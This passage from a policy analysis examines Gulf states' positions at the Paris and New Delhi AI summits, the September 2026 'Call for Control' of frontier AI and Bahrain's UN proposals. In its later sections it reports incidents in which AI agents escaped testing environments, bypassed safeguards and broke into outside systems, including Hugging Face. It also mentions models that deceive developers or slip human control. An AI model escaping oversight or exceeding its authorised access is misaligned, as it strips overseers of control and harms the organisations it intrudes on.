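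Presumably someone objected to that claim, or the chairs ran out of time to agree on it. It is unclear whether any Gulf state was among the 29. If one was, Gulf influence is more likely to be found in the working group than in the final days of drafting.

### Britain, the United States and the absent Gulf states

A UK government spokesperson told The Guardian, as HRD reports, that Britain agreed with much of the statement but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris on the same day. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson told reporters that Britain only ever signed up to initiatives in its national interest and that discussions were still going on that Tuesday, according to Reuters.

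The American reasons are less certain because the United States gave none at the time. CSIS writes that the United States reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That fits Vance's warning in his speech that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Britain, by contrast, thought the text did too little on governance and security, so the two most prominent refusals apparently had nearly opposite reasons.

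Saudi Arabia's absence from the lists does not show that it shared either reason. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, six are on none of the Paris lists: Britain, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Israel, the Philippines and Türkiye. Only Britain explained its absence on the record at the time. The lists also do not suggest a general Arab reluctance to sign, because Morocco and Djibouti are on all three and Egypt is on the Icelandic copy.

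Saudi Arabia's absence is more interesting than Bahrain's or Oman's. Like Kuwait and Qatar, it had senior people in Paris, but unlike them it had endorsed both earlier texts, so it most likely knew that a statement was on offer. It might have lacked time for approval at home, disliked a phrase about human rights, wanted to avoid choosing between Paris and Washington, or seen no benefit in signing, but there is no evidence for any of these explanations.

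### The Saudi delegation

Saudi Arabia sent a more senior figure to Paris than to Bletchley or Seoul. The foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, led the delegation on behalf of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, according to the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *On behalf of His Royal Highness the Crown Prince* (2025). Abdullah Alghamdi of SDAIA and the ambassador to France, Fahad Alruwaily, went with him. The ministry said the summit was about AI's impact on societies, ways to benefit from it and multilateral action for sustainable development. It reported no remarks by Prince Faisal.

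Alghamdi spoke on 10 February at a session that French President Emmanuel Macron and Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau also attended. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025) follows SPA's account of the speech. His theme was "comprehensive" governance, in which governments, businesses, civil society and underrepresented communities all take part. He warned that AI could worsen inequality, reinforce bias and favour some groups over others. He thought collaboration and transparency would reduce these risks and build trust.

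The rest was largely a list of Saudi achievements:

- 65 Saudi policies on the OECD's AI policy observatory, the third-highest number after the United States and the UK
- an Arabic-language observatory of AI policies and incidents for the Middle East
- a charter on AI ethics for the Islamic world, launched in Riyadh in September 2024
- a research and ethics centre in Riyadh that works under UNESCO's auspices

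An observatory that collects AI incidents could be of some use for frontier safety, since a record of smaller failures may help people anticipate worse ones. But Alghamdi presented it as a sign of regional transparency and, as reported, did not mention severe harm or frontier models. His Paris speech went less far on safety than his Seoul one, in which he discussed the safety of general-purpose AI and called for safety assessments. The Paris summit as a whole also went less far, and speakers tend to follow the agenda.

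His remarks make it harder to attribute the missing signature to the statement's content. He closed with a call for unified international efforts towards an "innovative, trustworthy, and inclusive AI ecosystem", wording very close to the signatories' own. He also offered Saudi help in shaping the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which the kingdom joined a year later. None of this resembles the American objections to multilateralism and inclusivity or the British complaint about national security, though a delegate may keep a security complaint out of a public speech.

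Saudi Arabia apparently also took part in a ministerial session that UNESCO held alongside the summit, with ministers from Morocco, Nigeria, Peru and several other countries. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Participates in UNESCO Discussions on AI Readiness* (2025) describes the session as a continuation of UNESCO's forums on AI ethics. Such events were quite separate from the unofficial ones on frontier AI and loss of human control, where Bengio was a constant presence. CSIS's account of the unofficial events mentions no Gulf official.

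### Kuwait, Qatar and a crowded week

Kuwait appears to have attended a summit in the series for the first time. Omar Al-Omar, its minister of state for communications, led officials from his ministry and two technology agencies. According to the Arab Times' *Kuwait delegation praises successful participation in Paris's 'Working for AI' summit* (2025), he wanted international cooperation on rules for the responsible use of AI. Sheikh Fahad Nayef Al-Sabah, a ministry official, went further and called for a unified regulatory framework. Another delegate, Manal Al-Maziad, wanted Kuwait to stay ahead in adopting AI.

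The Kuwaiti delegation's reported concerns were cybersecurity, data protection, ethics and jobs. It named no dangerous capabilities, though the unified framework it called for could cover them. By calling for common rules, the delegation publicly asked for more regulation, so it is difficult to read Kuwait's absence from the list as sympathy with Vance.

Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology confirmed the country's attendance in *Qatar Participates in the Third AI Action Summit in Paris*. Its minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, who had led the Qatari delegation in Seoul, met Al-Omar on the sidelines. They discussed digital technology, AI and support for innovation in the region, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Kuwait and Qatar Discuss Strengthening Cooperation in AI and Digital Technology* (2025). There is no record of either minister discussing frontier risk in Paris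 or explaining why his country did not sign.

There is no known record of a Bahraini or Omani delegation at the summit. Both governments attended competing events in the Gulf. Oman's technology ministry was at LEAP, a large technology conference in Riyadh that ran from 9 to 12 February, according to the Oman News Agency's *Oman Participates in Opening of "LEAP 2025" Events in Riyadh* (2025). Bahrain's finance minister led a delegation to the World Governments Summit in Dubai (GDN Online, 2025). A small government may well prefer a regional conference to one in Paris, whatever its view of AI safety.

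The Dubai event also kept senior Emiratis at home. Al Olama, the AI minister, attended a business reception there on 10 February, the first day of the Paris summit, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S. and U.A.E. Leaders Promote AI Collaboration at World Governments Summit*. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President meets leaders, delegation heads attending World Governments Summit 2025* (2025) reports that President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan received the prime minister of Kuwait and others in Dubai on 12 February.

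The National had reported on 6 February that the UAE would be represented in Paris, but there is no record of the representative's name or of any Emirati speech. The UAE may have sent an ambassador or junior official, which would fit the theory of a missing confirmation, since such a person might have needed to ask Abu Dhabi before agreeing to anything.

### The Emirati campus in France

The UAE did its main business in Paris before the summit began. Sheikh Mohamed met Macron on 6 February and attended the signing of an AI cooperation framework. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority, signed for the UAE, and the ministers Jean-Noël Barrot and Eric Lombard signed for France, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed meets Emmanuel Macron in Paris to discuss AI collaboration* (2025).

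The centrepiece is a one-gigawatt data-centre campus in France, with a capacity roughly equal to the output of a large nuclear reactor. France expected the Emirati financing to total €30 billion to €50 billion. The French government announced more than €109 billion of AI investment around the summit, so the UAE's share was between 28% and 46%.

Such a wide range suggests that the plan was at an early stage. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *UAE* (2025) says that a consortium of French and Emirati "champions" would make the investments "with the aim of" creating the campus, so the framework sets a goal but does not guarantee that the campus will be built. The two countries also planned to train specialists and to set up "virtual data embassies", which would presumably let each country keep control of data and AI systems it holds in the other's territory.

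Both governments continued the partnership after the summit. A Franco-Emirati business council met in Paris on 13 February, where companies from the two countries signed several partnerships, according to Akin's *UAE and French signed UAE-France Framework for Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Barrot and his Emirati counterpart welcomed the framework again in a call four days later. In May, Al Mubarak co-chaired a regular strategic dialogue with France in Paris, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strategic partnership focused on future* (2025).

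mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025) lists the secretary-general of the Supreme Council for National Security, the industry minister and the president's adviser on advanced technology among those who travelled with the president. It does not name Al Olama. The UAE was evidently willing to send its most powerful officials to Paris for AI infrastructure, but there is no sign that it made a comparable effort on the summit statement.

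The reported terms of the investment framework do not include testing frontier models or reducing severe risks. This is normal for an investment agreement, and a country can build data centres while also supporting safety work. G42 published its safety framework on the day the agreement was signed. But an agreement worth tens of billions of euros is stronger evidence of what the Emirati leadership wanted from France than a signature on the Paris statement that the UAE may not have given.

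### The summit's other initiatives

No Gulf state is among the nine founding members of the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, the largest project in the statement. The founders are Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The platform is meant to support shared data, open models, computing power and training for public benefit. Morocco's membership shows that an Arab country could join as a founder, but it is not known whether the founders approached any Gulf government.

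France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union also launched a coalition for sustainable AI with the support of 11 countries. It is unclear whether any of the 11 is a Gulf state. The coalition concerns AI's environmental impact, so a Gulf state's membership would suggest an interest in energy, a natural subject for the region, but would not indicate its position on biological weapons or loss of control.

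## The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026

Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Oman endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar are not listed as endorsers. It is the first main text of the summit series that Oman has endorsed, and the first since Seoul that Saudi Arabia has endorsed. It also covers danger less than any other main text in the series. The words "frontier", "catastrophic", "risk" and "safety" do not occur in it.

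### From 88 endorsements to 92

India announced the declaration on 21 February 2026, the day after the summit closed. The National reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, a total of 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined afterwards. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026), a summary by a civil-society project, gives a total of 91.

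The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. Colombia is the only entry not accounted for in the earlier counts, so it presumably joined last. Oman, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are numbers 61, 70 and 86. All three are also on the Belgrade copy, and none of the four entries that joined late is a Gulf state.

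Countries could take part in the summit without endorsing the declaration, or endorse it without taking part. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), a rough transcript of the ministers' session on 19 February, includes several examples. Costa Rica's minister spoke days before her country endorsed the declaration. Malaysia's digital minister cited it approvingly, but Malaysia is on neither list. Fiji, Hungary and Ireland had nobody in the room to speak when their turns came, but all three endorsed it.

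The absence of Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar is not evidence of a refusal. The chair went through the countries in roughly alphabetical order and did not call on any of the three when its turn would have come. They probably had no minister waiting to speak, though lower-ranking officials may have attended.

The list of endorsers is very broad, including China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, as well as the United States and the UK, which had both refused to sign in Paris. Of the six Bletchley countries missing from the Paris lists, all but Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text. Saudi Arabia was therefore one of several countries to return, and it is hard to conclude much from its decision.

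### The seven parts

The declaration has seven parts, which the Indian hosts called "chakras". Each comes with at least one voluntary initiative.

| Part | What the signatories want | Attached initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Affordable access to AI resources, and the connectivity to use them | A charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide adoption, including of open-source applications | A collection of successful uses that others can copy |
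| Secure and Trusted AI | Secure, trustworthy and robust AI | A shared collection of tools, with a guidance note |
| Science | More research infrastructure and joint work | A network of AI-for-science institutions |
| Access for Social Empowerment | Access to knowledge, services and opportunities | A platform for exchanging good practice |
| Human Capital | Training, AI literacy and reskilling | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
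| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Energy-efficient and affordable AI systems | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, which is about two pages long. The signatories mostly "take note of" the initiatives, the same weak wording that the Paris signatories used for the Seoul commitments. The strongest wording is on energy and infrastructure, where the signatories recognise that the principles "would guide us", a commitment missing from the part on security.

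The New Delhi Declaration promises to respect "national sovereignty" and, in the part on access to AI resources, "national laws". It contains very little that would worry a government concerned about foreign rules for its AI industry.

### "Secure and Trusted AI"

In the first of this part's three sentences, the signatories call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and to getting the most out of the technology. They want security because people will not adopt systems they distrust, whereas governments at Bletchley and Seoul wanted it because a capable model might do terrible damage.

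The second sentence carries most of the content. The signatories note that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". They then recognise the importance of four things:

- security in AI systems
- "industry-led voluntary measures"
- the adoption of technical solutions
- "appropriate policy frameworks" that enable innovation and promote the public interest

The phrase about understanding faintly echoes the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier AI. The New Delhi text drops the urgency and refers to "aspects" instead of risks. "Security in AI systems" is ambiguous. It could mean protecting people from what a system can do, but the more natural reading is protecting the system from attackers. Under that reading, a model would be secure if no hacker could break into it, even if it would explain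 to any customer how to culture a pathogen.

The list also puts companies first, with governments supplying frameworks that let them innovate. In the Seoul ministers' statement, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had recognised a growing government role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models. The signatories here mention neither outside evaluation nor thresholds.

The third sentence introduces the Trusted AI Commons, a platform for technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can use and adapt. This could be useful. If somebody contributed a good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, an Omani agency without its own laboratory could run it. But the signatories do not say what kinds of test they want, and a collection of only bias checks would also fit the description.

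The New Delhi Declaration contains no frontier-risk language and mentions neither the most capable models nor any severe harm. Even the Paris statement had called for "safe" AI and commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention either summit or the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out the same month. Endorsing the declaration therefore does not show whether a Gulf government is concerned about frontier risk.

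### A draft that hardly changed

EU governments received a late draft on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has the same seven parts in the same order as the final version, and its "Secure and Trusted AI" part is identical.

The other differences are small. The final text has corrected English in a few places and a wider list heading that covers international organisations. India also dropped the draft's blank for the number of countries, so the list could grow later without any change to the text.

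Observers had expected the declaration on the Friday, but it came out late on the Saturday, according to *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, a Fortune report (Nolan, 2026). Since the wording did not change, the hosts were probably waiting for governments to confirm. If anyone tried to reopen the passage on security in those last days, they did not succeed.

No change can be traced to a Gulf government. The draft of 10 February was already a revised one, so the substantive negotiation came earlier, and no account of it attributes any wording to a particular country. Egypt's minister said that his country had co-chaired the working group on access to AI resources, which shows that an Arab government could take part in the preparations. Alghamdi did not claim a similar role for Saudi Arabia in his speech.

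Russia came closest to a formal reservation. Its minister said it was joining on the understanding that its own laws and national security would guide how it carried out the initiatives. Alghamdi attached no such condition and did not mention the declaration.

### The Gulf delegations and their remarks

Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, led the UAE delegation on behalf of the president, as Abu Dhabi Media Office's *On behalf of the UAE President, Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi* (2026) had announced. He is the most senior representative the UAE is known to have sent to any of the four summits. He attended the opening session, but Dayanand's Gulf News report on his visit, *58 nations back AI cooperation push at global summit*, mentions no speech by him. Al Olama spoke for the UAE on a panel.

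Alghamdi again led the Saudi delegation, after the foreign minister had led it in Paris. Ambassador to India Haitham Al-Maliki and SDAIA deputy chief strategy officer Abdulrahman Habib accompanied him, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia highlights responsible leadership at AI Impact Summit in India* (2026). Saeed Al Mawali, the minister of transport, communications and information technology, spoke for Oman.

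| Speaker | Severe risk | Investment and adoption | Access and sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alghamdi, Saudi Arabia | Nothing | AI training for 1.2 million people; data centres; AI in health, energy and industry | "Sovereign capabilities" through Allam, an Arabic language model; an offer to share Saudi experience |
| Habib, Saudi Arabia | Nothing reported | AI for better government services and the environment | Joint international efforts on responsible use |
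| Al Olama, UAE | A comparison with Cold War talks on nuclear weapons | Fast adoption of ChatGPT; AI for quality of life | A voice for countries left out of AI talks; data centres and AI literacy abroad |
| Al Mawali, Oman | Nothing in the transcript | AI in justice, education and procurement | Accessibility, as a principle of national policy |

### Alghamdi in his own words

Reports of Alghamdi's speeches at the earlier summits are mostly paraphrases, so he might have named a severe harm that a reporter left out. Such an omission is much less likely for New Delhi, because the Digital Watch transcript covers his speech from beginning to end. In it, he does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or use the word "risk".

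He organised the speech around people, infrastructure and governance. Under infrastructure, he mentioned Humain, the Saudi national AI company, and Hexagon, which he called the world's largest government data centre. Hexagon had opened the month before.

On the governance pillar, Alghamdi said the Saudi framework followed international standards and would help AI to spread "securely, transparently, and with public trust". He did not mention dangerous models, though a remark on them would have fitted there. The two instruments he named, a National Data Index and a National AI Index, track the data maturity and AI readiness of more than 200 government bodies. These are sensible things to measure, but a ministry could presumably score well on both indexes without anyone testing what its models can do.

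The agenda left room for safety. In the same session, Singapore's Josephine Teo announced that her country would host a second scientific meeting on priorities for AI safety research. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, promised support for LawZero, a project in which Yoshua Bengio is building AI to police other AI. Most ministers made no such announcements or promises, so Alghamdi's silence was ordinary. It is weak evidence that severe risk was not a Saudi priority that week, but it does not suggest that the Saudis opposed discussing it.

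According to GCC Business News' *Saudi Arabia supports New Delhi AI Declaration; Drives Vision 2030*, Saudi Arabia separately said it backed the declaration because the principles matched the aims of Vision 2030, namely a knowledge economy, empowered citizens and technology for the good of humanity. This explanation, which is about development, is fuller than any that either Gulf signatory is known to have given for the Bletchley or Seoul texts.

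Habib spoke at a session on the new network of AI-for-science institutions, where he described Saudi rules that balance innovation with governance. The network is meant to pool research capacity and speed up the use of AI in science. It is separate from the similarly named network of safety institutes, which Saudi Arabia has not joined.

The "58 nations" in Dayanand's headline are members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which met on the sidelines of the summit and issued its own statement. The number is unrelated to the New Delhi list. According to Alghamdi, Saudi Arabia became the partnership's first Arab member that month, so the UAE was presumably not one of the 58.

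### Al Olama and the Cold War

Al Olama shared his panel with Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI. Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026) has the transcript, which is the fullest record of an Emirati minister speaking at any of the four summits.

The moderator asked Al Olama how countries could still build partnerships in a polarised world. He answered that when he became minister nine years earlier, nobody was trying to keep AI to themselves. Large language models and other "very powerful AI systems" had changed that, and countries were now forming rival groups. Even at the height of the Cold War, he said, there had been talks on nuclear proliferation and the danger of nuclear weapons, and countries like Switzerland had offered a venue for the talks. He thought the UAE could play that role for AI.

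This remark comes closer to describing severe risk than any other Gulf remark at New Delhi. He was talking about the most capable models, and his mention of nuclear weapons implies that he saw a serious problem. But he was comparing talks on AI to talks on nuclear weapons, not the technologies themselves, and he never said what AI might do that would make such talks necessary. The harm he named was the lack of dialogue. By the standard applied to the texts, the remark meets the half of the definition that concerns frontier models and only hints at the half that concerns severe risk.

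On regulation, however, he recalled that a European country had banned ChatGPT in the same month that the Emirati cabinet decided to embrace it. The UAE had judged that ChatGPT would do more good than harm, and would respond to any problems with "gradual restriction rather than going from zero to 100". He added that countries of the UAE's size "can't bully large companies", and that the UAE wanted its rules to be compatible with other countries' rules.

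This policy is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because the government can watch what happens and tighten the rules. It works much less well for the dangers in the Seoul statement, because a first attack with an AI-designed pathogen would do great harm before the government knew that a restriction was needed. Al Olama may not have had such cases in mind. He also called for "continuous proactive assessment" and gave social media as a warning, since governments had taken 15 years to act and now saw no answer except to restrict it. Testing models before release would fit that principle, but he did not propose it.

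In October 2023 he had warned of a "big catastrophe" if governments waited 20 years. The two statements are compatible, since slow and steady regulation can start early, but his tone had changed. The question in New Delhi was how to spread AI, which he was keen to do, and he pointed out that the UAE ranked first in Microsoft's report on AI diffusion.

Delegates may have spoken differently in private. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and national security "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it had reached the official outcome. The voluntary commitments companies announced at the summit, for example, covered data on how people use AI and testing in under-represented languages. It is unknown whether any Gulf delegate took part in the private conversations.

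### Oman's first appearance

Al Mawali's speech is the first known Omani contribution to the summit series. The transcript of the speech starts partway through a list of government AI projects that, he said, kept "human oversight and accountability at every stage".

He also presented Oman's general policy on the safe and ethical use of AI systems, which is based on fairness, transparency, accountability, human oversight, data protection and accessibility. Unlike the New Delhi declaration, the policy has "safe" in its title. But human oversight here most likely means that an official checks a decision before it affects a citizen, whereas the Seoul ministers were worried about a model that actively evades the people in charge of it. Requiring an official to approve each decision would not help much against that.

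Oman has no developer anywhere near the frontier, so a policy for users of AI is what one would expect from it.

### Agreements with Indian partners

The UAE's main business in New Delhi was with Prime Minister Modi, whom Sheikh Khaled met on 19 February. PMINDIA's *Visit of the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi* (2026) lists three results:

- a term sheet for a supercomputer cluster in India, between G42, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI and India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing
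- a memorandum on health, which includes digital health
- an office for the Abu Dhabi National Insurance Company in GIFT City, a financial district in Gujarat

The supercomputer is the most important for AI. Modi and the UAE's president had announced it on 19 January, when the president visited India, and the term sheet starts the process of setting it up. The cluster will be part of India's national AI programme, open to public and private users for research, product development and commercial work. PMINDIA's account does not mention safety testing, although researchers could use such a machine for that too.

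Sheikh Khaled and Modi also discussed data centres, space and nuclear energy, and Modi's side encouraged Emirati sovereign funds to keep investing in India. As in Paris a year earlier, the Emirati leadership focused on computing power and investment. There is no sign that it tried to influence the summit's text.

G42 signed one agreement that does concern risk. The National reported a preliminary deal with Credo AI, an American company that sells AI governance tools. The two plan to work on risk monitoring, policy design and education for governments and companies. The stated concern was bias, so the deal has little to do with the biological and cyber threats in G42's own safety framework.

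Saudi Arabia announced no comparable deal with India. Modi and Alghamdi discussed cooperating on data and AI and exchanging expertise, according to Riyadh Daily's *Indian Prime Minister, SDAIA President Discuss AI Cooperation* (2026). There is no known Omani agreement either. There is also no known record of a Gulf national pavilion at the venue, though Switzerland had one.

### Geneva in 2027 and the UAE in 2028

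Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced both future hosts, Switzerland and the UAE, in New Delhi. Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE to host AI Impact Summit in 2028* (2026) reports that Parmelin was interested in working with the UAE ahead of the Geneva meeting, and that Sheikh Khaled thanked him for this when they met. Modi welcomed both hosts. No other Gulf government is known to have offered to host a summit in the series. SDAIA's Global AI Summit in Riyadh is a separate event.

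It is still unclear whether the UAE will be a co-chair in Geneva or only a partner. WAM reported that it will be a co-chair, which is plausible because India co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted the next one. The difference would matter, since France and India published the Paris statement together as co-chairs, while a partner might only help with the arrangements.

Al Olama's statement for the occasion was about dialogue, ties between nations and "joint policies that promote the responsible use of AI". He also wanted faster adoption, and he did not name any severe risk.

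Parmelin wants the Geneva summit to deal with AI and international law and to work towards commonly accepted rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He also urged smaller countries to organise so that a few powers do not govern AI alone. Al Olama had raised much the same concern about talks limited to 20 or 25 countries.

A focus on law could bring severe risks back into the summit texts. The Seoul passage on biological and chemical weapons, which Saudi Arabia and the UAE both accepted, is based on existing treaties. If the UAE co-chairs, it could ask for similar wording in Geneva at little diplomatic risk. As host in 2028, it could put the wording in the first draft.

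## Competing explanations of the Gulf positions

Gulf governments have seldom said why they signed a summit text. Saudi Arabia gave a reason once, saying that the New Delhi principles matched the aims of Vision 2030. Otherwise, the best evidence is what officials said about AI in other settings. They rarely mentioned the summits there, so explaining a signature involves some guesswork. Four explanations are worth testing.

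| Explanation | Who voices it | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about severe risk | Bahrain's foreign minister; Al Olama in 2023 | Officials name particular dangers without prompting and ask for limits on developers |
| Standing, and a seat where others make the rules | Saudi officials and state media; Al Olama in New Delhi | Governments seek seats and hosting rights whatever the subject, and advertise them |
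| Access, investment and national control | Saudi and Emirati ministers | Senior people work on chips, data centres and deals, and avoid rules that could get in the way |
| The low cost of signing | No official, for obvious reasons | Governments sign nearly every text on offer and do little afterwards |

More than one of these can be true, and the six governments may well differ in which one fits them.

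### The September call for control

The best recent evidence of Gulf concern comes from outside the summit series. On 21 September 2026, the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the UAE were among 22 political leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement launched by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister.

The signatories write that the rapid development of frontier models poses "serious risks to safety and security" without proper management. They point out that capable systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they insist that AI must stay under human control. This barely meets the definition of frontier-risk language. It is less explicit than the Seoul ministers' statement because the signatories do not mention biological weapons or describe how a model might permanently escape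 human oversight.

The measures, however, are stronger than anything in the summit texts that Gulf governments have signed. Companies would accept mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators would get enough access to judge the risks, and governments would share reports of serious incidents. UN members would explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. At Seoul, the UAE agreed only to help look for thresholds.

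The Emirati signature is surprising because Al Olama had argued for something quite different in July at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a forum for all member states. According to WAM's *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), he wanted governments to shift attention from regulating technology to governing its outcomes, and from individual AI models to "integrated ecosystems". As reported, he named no severe risk. He also promoted an Emirati plan to use agentic AI in half of all government operations within two years.

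That is hard to reconcile with the September statement, because a pre-deployment test applies to an individual model before it has had any outcomes to govern.

The Emirati view may have changed in response to events. Later in July, OpenAI said that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A government worried about severe risk would react to such news. But the two ministers run different departments, and the foreign ministry may have signed without asking whether the text fitted Al Olama's approach. The first explanation would be much more plausible if Al Olama publicly backed testing before deployment.

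The September statement is also a partial response to calls that month by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and others to slow AI development. The signatories cite warnings from scientists and executives about the pace of development but, as The Straits Times points out, don't ask anyone to slow down. Bahrain and the UAE therefore endorsed the concern without calling for a slowdown. This doesn't show that either opposed one, since Canada, Germany and Singapore signed the same wording.

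Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar are not on the list of 21 September. The organisers left the statement open for more leaders to endorse, and it is unclear whom they had approached beforehand, so these absences, like most absences from the summit lists, are weak evidence of the states' positions.

### Bahrain at the United Nations

Bahrain is on none of the summit lists, yet its foreign minister, Abdullatif Al Zayani, has made the most specific proposal of any Gulf official in 2026. Bahrain also had an unusually good platform in its elected seat on the UN Security Council for 2026–27, which Al Zayani mentioned with pride in remarks that GDN Online reported.

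Bahrain was a member of the UN Security Council on 23 September, when Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed it. Amodei warned of biological weapons and of losing control of advanced models, and asked for common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). That article gives the positions of the United States, China, Britain and France, but not Bahrain's. The Reuters story that Arab News published as *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* doesn't give Bahrain's position either. Reporters usually concentrate on the permanent members, so Bahrain may have spoken without being covered.

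Bahrain's position that week is fairly clear anyway. Al Zayani had signed the call for control two days earlier, and two days later, at the General Assembly, he renewed Bahrain's request for a binding framework to guarantee the safe development of AI, according to Infobae's *Bahréin denunció ante la ONU una crisis de seguridad* (2026). No summit text has been binding, so Bahrain was asking for more than any of the Gulf states that had signed one. As reported, he did not name a danger from AI in that speech.

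Most of the speech was about war. Al Zayani said that forces and militias aligned with Iran had carried out about 7,000 attacks on countries in the region, using more than 5,200 drones and 1,700 ballistic missiles.

The war apparently shaped his view of AI too. On 28 October he joined an online meeting to follow up on the call for control, which drew leaders from 31 countries, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). WAM's *البحرين تحذر من استغلال الجماعات المسلحة للذكاء الاصطناعي وتدعو لاتفاقية دولية لتنظيمه* reports that he warned there about armed groups using AI models to write missile-guidance software. He said Bahrain regarded the risks of advanced models as a matter of international peace and security. He called for an international convention on AI, which Bahrain's crown prince, Salman bin Hamad Al Khalifa, had first proposed at the General Assembly in 2024.

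This statement names a severe harm and a measure. Its reasoning resembles the Seoul ministers' passage on biological weapons, although Bahrain had no part in that text.

Bahrain's UN ambassador, Jamal Fares Al Rowaiei, took a similar position in a Security Council debate, according to Metro Journal, a Malayalam-language news site. He wanted international rules for AI in warfare and human control over critical military decisions. He also wanted states to hold people accountable for supplying terrorist and armed groups with advanced technology.

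Much of this is about military AI, which overlaps only partly with frontier AI, since the software that steers a drone can be simple. Worrying about militias also doesn't imply worrying about models that deceive their developers, although Al Zayani put his name to wording on human control in September. Binding rules would restrict Bahrain very little, because it has no developer near the frontier. But Oman and Kuwait are in much the same position and are not known to have asked for a treaty. Bahrain first asked for one in 2024, long before the break-ins of summer 2026 drew wide attention to the subject.

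### A seat where others make the rules

A desire for standing explains Saudi behaviour better than concern about AI's dangers does. The kingdom sent a large delegation to the Geneva dialogue in July. A report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, *السعودية تشارك بوفد وزاري في الحوار العالمي لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي*, presents the country as an "influential partner" in shaping advanced technologies, and mentions safe and reliable governance but no particular danger. Alghamdi similarly affirmed Saudi support for "responsible and safe use" of AI when he met the head of the International Labour Organization, according to Arab News' *Kingdom highlights responsible AI governance in Geneva talks* (2026).

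Saudi coverage of the summits follows the same pattern. State media publicised the kingdom's part in the International AI Safety Report but left out most of the dangers the report describes. This is roughly what one would expect if standing were the main goal.

A study that Saudi Arabia's SDAIA presented at its side event in Geneva fits the explanation less well. The study is about governing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. It reviews proposals that include an international agency, according to Almowaten's *السعودية تعزز ريادتها العالمية في حوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Reviewing proposals doesn't commit Saudi Arabia to any of them, but a body with no interest in the most advanced systems would probably have chosen another topic.

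The best evidence that the UAE is seeking standing is its successful bid to host the 2028 summit and Al Olama's suggestion in New Delhi that the country could be a venue for talks between rival powers. Hosting raises a country's standing regardless of what is in the final text.

The Paris summit is the main difficulty for the explanation that Gulf governments mainly wanted visibility. Saudi Arabia sent its foreign minister but is not on any known list of signatories, and a government seeking visibility would have had good reason to sign.

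Standing also explains only part of these positions, because a government might want a seat in order to strengthen the rules, weaken them or just be present. Al Zayani asked in October that all countries take part in setting and evaluating standards for advanced models, so he evidently wanted a seat and was concerned about risk as well.

### Access, investment and control at home

Gulf ministers talk about access to AI more than anything else. The Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) made this its message from Geneva in *Saudi Arabia Calls for Global Partnership to Bridge AI Gaps*, which refers to the gaps between countries that have AI and countries that do not. Okaz likewise lists fair access among the delegation's aims. Such a partnership is a measure against the danger of missing out on AI, but faster diffusion could make misuse harder to contain.

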